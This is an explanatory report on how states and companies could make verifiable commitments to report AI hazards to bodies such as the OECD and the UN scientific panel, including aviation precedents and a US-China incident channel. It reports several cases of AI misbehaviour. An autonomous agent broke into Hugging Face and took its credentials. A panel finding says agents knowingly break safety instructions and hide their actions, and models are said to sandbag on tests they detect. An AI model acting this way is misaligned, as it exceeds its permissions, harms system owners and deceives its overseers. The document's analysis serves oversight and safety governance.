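# Verifiable commitments by states and companies to report AI hazards to international bodies

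## What would be reported, by whom and to whom

A commitment to report AI hazards is a promise by a state or a company to tell an international body about newly found dangers in artificial intelligence systems. In most versions, the state or company also promises to send regular figures on the industry. The reports would give a panel of scientists information to work from, so that governments with no leading AI company in their country could still learn about the risks. Most of the information would come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A commitment is verifiable if someone other than the state or company that made it can find out whether it is being kept.

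No state or company appears to be under an international duty to report AI hazards in a way that an outside body can check. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted rules that oblige companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, and that international institutions had called for reporting systems without putting any into effect. More national reporting laws are now taking effect, and a United Nations scientific panel exists. The closest thing to an international filing is the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which companies have been able to describe their safety practices since February 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* mentions submissions from 20 organisations. Those submissions describe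 how a company manages risk, not the specific hazards its testers find.

### Hazards and incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has the most developed vocabulary for AI incidents and hazards. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is a similar event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards, and a hazard can arise at any stage of a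 system's life, including before release.

Wei and Heim define a hazard as a condition inside the system and count a near miss as an incident. A company with a duty to report "incidents" would therefore have to report a near miss under their definition but not under the OECD's.

After an incident, somebody usually has a reason to report it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agent exploited weaknesses in how the company processed datasets, reached internal data and service credentials, and carried out thousands of actions across its servers. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI attributed it to its own models.

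Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept the model from general release. It said the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) carries the label "AI hazard" because the news reports described no harm. The account of what the model could do came from Anthropic itself. With no victim to complain and no damaged server to investigate, outsiders would have had very little evidence of the hazard if the company had kept quiet.

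Both labels come from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which depends on press coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service gathers over 150,000 news articles a day, language models classify the relevant ones, and each event gets the label that most of its articles receive. The classification is rough, and one article about Mythos was labelled an incident on the reasoning that the discovery of the flaws was itself a harm. The monitor had about 19,000 entries by mid-November 2026, but it cannot include hazards that no journalist has written about.

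The same list shows how broadly "plausibly" can be interpreted. Its hazards for 12 November 2026 included an Indian contract for intelligence satellites and a warning about jobs from a governor of the US Federal Reserve. A reporting duty that broad would overwhelm the office receiving the reports, so any workable commitment needs a threshold. One option is the OECD's category of "serious AI hazard". It covers hazards that could plausibly lead to deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or harm on a similar scale, though Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

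Gomez and Machado propose a narrower list in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. They would raise an international alarm at once, before anyone confirms harm, when an AI system helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a developer loses control of a system. The developer who first sees such a danger usually cannot see its later effects, so a rule that waits for confirmed harm will tend to produce a report too late for anyone to intervene.

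### The server-software case

Suppose a frontier developer is internally testing an unreleased model, and the model finds serious flaws in server software that a large share of the world's websites use. Nobody has been harmed, but anyone who had the details could break into those servers until the software's maintainers issue a fix. The details are therefore an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. The developer's own government may want to keep the details to itself, either to protect its own servers first or to use the flaws against another country.

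The case is invented but stays close to the facts of Mythos. When Anthropic published its technical account of that model, it withheld details of more than 99% of the flaws because they had no patch yet. Anthropic did tell the public that the flaws existed, whereas in the invented case nobody outside the company knows that they exist.

### Notification and declaration

The term "reporting" tends to cover two different promises, one to give notification after a discovery and the other to submit a declaration by a set date.

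| | Notification | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A newly found hazard or other event | The calendar |
| When it is due | Within a set time of the discovery | At fixed intervals, such as every quarter |
| What it would contain | What the system did, how testers found out, how severe the danger is, who is exposed, what the developer has done so far | Computing power used, test results, incident counts, share of research done by AI |
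| If nothing has happened | No report | A report all the same |

The last row matters most for checking. If a declaration is due on 1 March and does not arrive, the receiving office knows by 2 March. If no notification arrives, the office cannot tell whether the developer found no hazard or found one and did not report it. A declaration form could reduce this uncertainty by including a line for the number of hazards found since the last filing, even if that number is zero. A developer that wanted to hide a hazard would then have to sign a false statement, which is a bigger step than not sending a notification.

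Declarations would help a panel track how fast AI is advancing, which requires the same figures from every developer, on the same definitions, for several years running. In the server-software case, a declaration might show a jump in the model's scores on security tests, but perhaps months late and without identifying the software at risk, so that warning would have to come by notification.

### What a report looks like

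The OECD has already drafted a form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started from 88 candidate items in four existing systems, one of them a portal for product recalls. They kept ten items that appeared in at least three of the four and added nineteen that filled gaps, which makes 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of what happened
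- how the AI system relates to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale that runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster
- the type of harm

The optional items include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, the organisation behind it, the people affected, the system's degree of autonomy, any action taken and the steps to reproduce the event.

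An ordinary fraud fits this form well. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost 830,000 euros to swindlers who used AI-generated video to pose as Brad Pitt. The harm is economic, the affected person is a consumer, and the amount lost is known.

The server-software case fits the form badly. The reporter could record its severity, since the scale includes "hazard" and "serious hazard", but could only forecast the type of harm and would leave the amount blank. The options for how widely the system is in use start at a pilot project, so an unreleased model would have to go under "other". The biggest problem is the fields for supporting material and steps to reproduce, which help an investigator when the report is about a scam but would amount to instructions for an attack if filled in fully here. Oddly, the form doesn't require the name of the model.

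Filing the form is also voluntary. Perset and colleagues meant it to complement national rules, and they describe the sharing of information between countries as "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws". A government could withhold the server flaws under the exception for security laws and remain within the framework. None of the 29 criteria covers computing power or AI's share of research, so declarations would need a separate form.

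### The route of a report

In the fullest version of the reporting route, a developer reports a hazard to a national authority, the government office that receives such reports. The authority passes the report to an international body, and a scientific panel publishes a summary of what it has learned. The report can stall at any step.

A report can stall first inside the company. The testers who watched the model find the flaws may wonder whether it got lucky, and their managers may want another round of tests before they tell anyone. The company also has to consider its release date, reputation and competitors, and it may fear a fine. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and noted that few systems combine learning with punishment, because the two aims require conflicting designs. People who expect a penalty are slow to volunteer the evidence for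 it. A more respectable motive for holding back a report is that every additional reader could leak it. Unauthorised users got into the restricted preview of Mythos, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Global Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI Model* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports.

The national authority has its own reasons to delay or withhold a report. According to the same summary, governments were seeking early access to Mythos to reduce the risks before a public release. An authority that learned of the server flaws would naturally want to repair its own country's systems before telling other governments, and its intelligence services might prefer that the flaws not be repaired at all. The government might also be reluctant to show rivals how capable its companies' models have become.

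An international body would hold secrets supplied by states that distrust one another. It might restrict a report to a few officials in case the details helped an attacker, or delay it because the state that sent it objects and the body needs that state to keep reporting. The panel at the end of the route has no regulatory power and writes for everyone. It could safely publish only a general statement about the server flaws until a fix was released, perhaps that a model has found serious weaknesses in common software.

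Older industries avoid such blockages by offering several reporting channels. Wei and Heim report that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate ones for pilots, technicians, flight attendants and other staff. In the server-software case, the model has no users or victims yet, so for now only the developer's employees know about the hazard, unless the developer hosts an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with continuing access to its models and staff. Some other dangers are not visible to the developer. Gomez and Machado describe state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and were uncovered by national intelligence and investigative journalism. In such cases, a government would have to start the report.

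### Accuracy and completeness

Verification is any process that gives one party reason, beyond another's word, to believe that the other is keeping a commitment. For reports, it has to cover both accuracy, meaning that what the developer or state reported is true, and completeness, meaning that the report left out nothing reportable. A developer in the server-software case could submit an accurate but incomplete report by describing three flaws truthfully and omitting a fourth at its government's request.

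Accuracy is easier to check than completeness, because the checker has a claim to start from. An inspector with access to the model could rerun the test, and the software's maintainers could confirm a flaw from a description of it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 of them across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. Maintainers can test the reports they receive but can't tell whether Anthropic has disclosed every flaw its models found. It probably hasn't, since it sends out only findings that people have reviewed and puts the most severe ones first.

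Checking that reports are complete means looking for hazards that nobody has reported. This requires either access to records where an omission would show up, such as the developer's test logs, or a second source that picks up some of the same events. Aviation has several such sources. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the total and added detail to another 7%. Nobody could calculate a comparable percentage for hazards in unreleased AI models today, because there is no second list to compare with the developers' own. Declarations have a milder form of the same problem, since a figure for computing power may be correct for every data centre listed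 but leave one out.

### Five views

People disagree about how extensive a reporting system should be. The most modest proposal is for a scientific panel to work from what companies publish or volunteer, with no new duties for anyone. Supporters of confidential notification want developers to be able to report hazards privately, with an assurance that they won't be penalized as a result. Others want national laws that require companies to report to their governments, which would then pass the reports on. Advocates of a treaty want to require states themselves to report, and to give an international body the power to check what they send. Opponents think states should not give this kind of information to an international body at all.

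## The case for a scientific panel that relies on published and volunteered evidence

Under the most modest of the five views, companies would still decide what to report. An international panel of scientists would read what companies, universities and governments publish, ask companies for more, and summarise the evidence for every government. Supporters think companies would tell the panel more because it could not fine them, block their releases or demand documents.

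*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version of this idea. Its seven authors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The panel would regularly assess what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what dangers follow. It would use agreed measures of progress and help to produce them where none existed. It would also stay out of regulation and protect companies' intellectual property, so that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information at a high level of detail".

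The proposal leaves most of its reasoning implicit, but it is easy to reconstruct. A developer that shows a regulator an alarming test result risks an order to delay its product. Showing the same result to a panel with no such power is much less risky, provided the panel keeps it from competitors. Wei and Heim's observation that few reporting systems combine learning with punishment supports this reasoning. A panel would also require very little of governments. They would not have to admit inspectors or pass laws, so the work could start before rival states had agreed on any rules.

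Company leaders are among the authors, which is some evidence that developers would cooperate with such a panel. But one would expect developers to prefer this kind of panel anyway, since it could never compel them to do anything.

Ho and colleagues' *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body, a "Commission on Frontier AI" in which governments would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks. A separate organisation would set safety standards and do any monitoring of compliance. Ho and colleagues divided the work by function and precedent, but the split would also help with trust, because a company that briefed the Commission would not be briefing its inspector. They expected the Commission to struggle with politicisation and a shortage of research on advanced AI to assess.

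### The climate panel as a model

Both proposals borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research that others have published. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Scientists join working groups on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit warming. They use peer-reviewed literature to write a long report and a short summary for policymakers, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. The cycle usually takes five to seven years. Critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach political compromise, but governments are more likely to use the findings when they have approved every sentence of the summary.

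States report their greenhouse gas emissions under the climate treaties, not to the IPCC. The IPCC can rely on published literature because researchers outside government and industry can measure temperatures, ice and carbon dioxide themselves. Nobody outside the company can do the same with an unreleased AI model. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures cited by the UN's AI panel, and much of the newest information about those models is proprietary. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's method exactly would therefore miss much of what governments most want to know.

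Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution could be rigorous, fast and acceptable to every government at once, and they recommended two assessments. The UN would run a broad one on a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write a second report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone, drawing on more than peer-reviewed papers. The network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host it. The British government had already commissioned a forerunner of the second report in 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. That earlier report relied on published sources, some not peer-reviewed, and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data.

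The UN later chose an intermediate option, a panel of scientists that reports every year and covers nearly everything. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a scientist-led UN process, arguing that it could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set out the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They must produce one report a year that informs policy without prescribing it, and may add shorter briefs on particular topics.

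The resolution limits the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Members may consult outside experts informally, but no clause lets them request data from a company or a state, or obliges anyone to answer such a request. The Assembly encouraged companies to support the panel through voluntary contributions, which have to be public, but the resolution doesn't mention contributions of data. The Assembly may revisit the mandate when it reviews the UN's digital policies at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027.

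Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, and it has no rule on when a member should stand aside.

The panel also has to keep out of military matters. These are hard to separate from other AI hazards, because defenders, criminals and armies can all use the same ability to find software flaws. The panel has already had to make this separation once, when it decided that the malicious use of chemical and biological technology was outside its mandate wherever the military was involved.

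The recorded vote on the panel came six months after the resolution, when the General Assembly appointed its members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts recommended by the Secretary-General. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. US opposition is awkward for a body that depends on goodwill, since companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models and the US government regards the panel as an overreach. American companies can still choose to cooperate with it, and two of the 40 members are American.

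### What the panel could not find out

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. In it, the panel acknowledges how much it depends on companies. Developers largely design the safety tests by which others judge them. The law compels some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each developer sets its own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them.

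Test results that are reported honestly can also mislead. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, or it may detect that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose. A company could therefore volunteer all the evidence it has and still give the panel a wrong impression of its model.

The panel also says it cannot yet reach confident conclusions on some questions, including how far AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons, how AI will affect employment, and whether any of the more than 40 types of governance instrument work in practice. More company data would help with these only slowly, because the underlying science is young. The panel also could not find standardised measurement and reporting of the energy and water AI consumes over its whole life cycle. Here, a regular declaration from each company would fill much of the gap.

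In a release that accompanied the report, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may no longer be able to act on it by the time it is clear. The panel asks for regular, structured discussion between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests the UN as one possible host. It does not propose a duty to report, which would be hard to reconcile with a mandate that rules out prescriptions. A fuller report is due in 2027.

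The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the assessment that Britain commissioned, for the points about goodwill and timing. With the panel's own report, the world has roughly the two reports that Pouget and colleagues wanted. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the first edition of the British-commissioned assessment, is the first author of the 2026 edition, and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

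### What companies already volunteer

Companies publish a fair amount. A panel can use their answers under the Hiroshima framework, which originated with the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies, to compare how they manage risk, but it can't learn from those answers what the companies' tests found.

Some developers go further and write about particular models. The panel's preliminary report cites two pages that Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, so a government with no AI company of its own could learn of the model from a UN document. This is what a panel that relies on published and volunteered evidence is meant to do. But the panel had no way to find out what Anthropic had left off those pages.

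Developers can also publish anonymous totals showing how people use their products. The panel includes such figures among the ways to track a system after release and cites Clio, a tool that researchers at Anthropic built to study conversations without exposing individual users. Companies follow no common standard for this analysis, so their totals are hard to compare. The developer of a model that anyone can download may have no usage data to share, because the model runs on other people's machines.

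The panel had to use outside estimates of computing power. It reports that the United States holds 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters and China 15%. The underlying research covers only publicly known clusters, so these percentages would leave out any that a government or company had built in secret.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested reserving the main expert committee for people with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have sat on an advisory council that met the experts at least three times a year. Morse and colleagues thought regular meetings might make companies more willing to share what they know. The Assembly did not include such a council in the resolution, so the panel has no standing forum in which companies give it evidence. However, four of the panel's 40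 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

### The objection from selection

A panel that relies on volunteered evidence sees what companies choose to show it. A developer might share nine accurate, reassuring test results and withhold a tenth, and the panel would have no log to check them against. Protecting trade secrets and giving up regulatory power may make a company more willing to talk, but neither gives it a reason to volunteer its most damaging result.

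Supporters can answer that companies are not the panel's only source. The panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months after it happened, and the IPCC could hardly have produced anything comparable in that time. The accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory. The agents had a goal that their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let them. The panel also concluded more broadly that current training methods can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they do.

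However, the episode was an incident, and its victim went public before OpenAI did. It shows that a panel can quickly explain an event that is already public, but it is much weaker evidence that the panel would hear about a hazard known only to the company that found it.

Another possible answer is that companies will share more once they have seen the panel handle sensitive material well. Nobody can yet tell whether they will, because the panel's members took up their seats only in February 2026 and the panel has no public record of receiving confidential data.

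### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown its independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The report also contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity. They do not oppose the panel, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating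 it.

Their most serious criticism is that the panel, after warning that developers test their own systems, bases its account of AI's capabilities heavily on material from developers or people close to them. This seems a little harsh on one of their examples, METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing, because METR is a non-profit that runs its own tests. But METR can only test a model that a company has released or agreed to give it access to. The preliminary report doesn't explain how the panel corrects for the origin of its evidence, and Tucker and colleagues have good reason to ask for an explanation.

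The panel has explained fairly fully how it stays independent of governments and the UN itself. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and drafting staff answer to the panel on matters of substance. According to the September release, the panel's findings are also "not subject to UN review or approval", so governments cannot edit them line by line as they can with the IPCC's summaries. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

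None of this addresses influence from companies, and one part of it creates a new problem. Tucker and colleagues would prefer that the panel publish its members' disagreements rather than play them down. A consensus rule also makes it harder for the panel to report newly found hazards, because scientists outside the company have had no chance to study them.

Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, traces much of the trouble to the resolution. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, richer countries refused, and the negotiators settled on a vague text that left the panel to write its own rules. The panel could still adopt stricter rules, including public declarations of interest, without going back to the Assembly. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues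 that the panel's questions are not purely scientific, because any decision about what counts as a risk or an opportunity reflects political assumptions. His criticism applies most to topics such as how poorer countries should build up computing capacity, and less to more ordinary technical questions such as whether a model can break into a server.

### The server-software case under this view

In the server-software case, the panel would learn of the flaws only if the developer told it or went public. If the developer announced that the flaws existed but withheld the details, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the panel could explain to all 193 UN member states what such a model meant for their servers. That would help countries with few specialists, although the developer's announcement would already have given the basic warning.

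A developer that preferred to keep the matter private would have little reason to approach the panel. Its members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and the resolution sets out no procedure for receiving secrets. The body that Suleyman and colleagues proposed would at least have protected intellectual property, but a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous because attackers could use it, whatever its commercial value. Sharing the list "at a high level of detail" with the panel would increase the number of people who could leak it, so the developer would be wise to withhold specifics until the software's maintainers had issued a fix.

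If the developer's government wanted to use the flaws against another country, it could also object that they were a military matter and outside the panel's mandate.

The panel would be more useful once the fix was out. It could compare the case with similar findings from other developers, ask whether the ability to find such flaws was spreading, and tell governments how long they were likely to have before the next one. Supporters could fairly say that this is what a scientific panel is for, but the people running the exposed servers would have needed someone else to warn them weeks or months earlier.

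## The case for confidential notification without penalties

Supporters of confidential notification want operators of exposed systems to get warnings earlier. People are slow to report problems they may be punished for, so an office that wants early reports should keep them confidential and impose no fines.

A similar argument applies to rival governments, which can warn each other without trusting each other or agreeing on how to regulate AI. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident, and writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government in that position would want to send a warning for its own sake, because the other side might otherwise retaliate.

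### How aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no regular way to pass the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, opened a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976 and works like this:

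1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an event on a form and sends it to NASA. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter to clear up a detail.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it. The reporter now has proof of filing, and NASA no longer has the name.
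4. The analysts take out the names of people and companies, and blur dates, times and anything else that could identify someone.
5. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. A selection of the reports goes into a database that anyone can search.

FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the same violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot filed within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently and has had no other violation in the past five years. These protections don't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of qualifications. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

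In the OECD's terms, the system gives leniency for hazards but not for the worst incidents. It supplements a legal duty to report accidents.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all, which is good evidence that people will report mistakes under these conditions. The evidence that this reporting made flying safer is weaker. Individual alerts have led to corrected charts and procedures, but airliners also gained better equipment over the same decades, including the ground-proximity alarms that the FAA required after the Dulles crash, so the effects are hard to separate. NASA also cautions that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common the problem is, because people choose what to report.

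Pilots are also more likely to report when the waiver benefits them. It is worth most to a pilot who expects to be caught anyway, such as one who strayed from an assigned altitude while a controller was watching on radar. A developer that finds a hazard in an unreleased model is not being watched in this way, so a waiver would probably give it less reason to report.

Anonymity would also be harder to copy. Hundreds of thousands of people work in American aviation, and any of them could have reported a confusing runway sign, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If NASA had received an anonymous report of the Mythos findings in April 2026, any competitor could have guessed that it came from Anthropic. A reporting system for AI would have to rely more on the promise not to punish and less on hiding who reported.

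### Exchanges among companies and among safety institutes

The nearest thing to this among AI companies is an agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws that could compromise the safety or security of a frontier model
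- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to one
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone to build a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack

The last item matters most because it covers hazards that haven't harmed anyone yet. A company could tell its competitors that models at a certain capability level had begun to do something dangerous, and they could check their own. But the agreement covers only the Forum's members, who at the time included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer, and no government is entitled to the reports. The Forum appears to have published no count of what its members have shared, so outsiders can't tell how often they warn each other, if at all.

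Governments have their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began meeting in November 2024 and has since changed its name to stress measurement and evaluation. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises on the same models, which should help them understand each other's warnings, but they have announced no procedure for sending them.

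More is known about exchanges between an institute and a single company. In 2025 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. It told OpenAI privately, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and both then described the episode publicly. Confidential notification worked here much as its supporters hope, although the warning went from the government to the company. It is harder to get a company to volunteer bad news that the government hasn't found.

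### The channel between the United States and China

US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US restrictions on technology, and the talks ended without a joint statement or a date for another round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue.

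The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". Beijing soon confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that their common ground was a fear that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology.

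This time the two governments gave the job to their trade negotiators. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that diplomats and science officials had led the Geneva talks, and said the trade teams were a practical choice because they already met often. It also expected the new talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue. They held its first session during trade consultations between 20 and 23 September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the arrangement in Washington, and each government published its own account.

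In the Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", and "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), uses almost the same words but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, throughout. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text mentions no such agreement. The Chinese text also places the next exchange in November, while the American text places it "by November".

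Trump immediately set limits, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is compatible with an emergency channel, but it suggests that he would want any message to reveal as little as possible about what American models can do.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This testing reveals hazards, but he spoke of sharing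 methods, not results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. Biden and Xi had put a narrower version in writing in November 2024, when both governments recorded that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

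The two governments had agreed that the incident channel should exist and decided who would lead the talks about it, but by late November neither appeared to have announced that it was open.

### What the two governments have not settled

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. These points were still open two months later. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times explainer, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

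An undated two-page draft, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, starts from the premise that mistrust makes a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system the most feasible kind.

| | What the governments have announced | What the draft proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents"; serious ones, according to Bessent | Death of or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour |
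| Deadline | None | 48 hours |
| Staff | None named for the channel | Existing secure contact points, ideally in the national AI institutes, with a joint group of developers reviewing reports |
| Contents | None | A description of the model, what failed, whether the failure is contained, its effects and the follow-up |
| Penalties | Not mentioned | None |

The draft's numerical thresholds need revision. A fraud in which a woman lost 830,000 euros to someone impersonating Brad Pitt would meet the threshold for a message between Washington and Beijing, but an accident that killed one person and did no other damage would not. More seriously, every trigger requires harm to have already happened, so a developer that lost control of a model and regained it before it caused harm would have nothing to report.

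Experts interviewed by VOA in the autumn suggested different thresholds for notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and said both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

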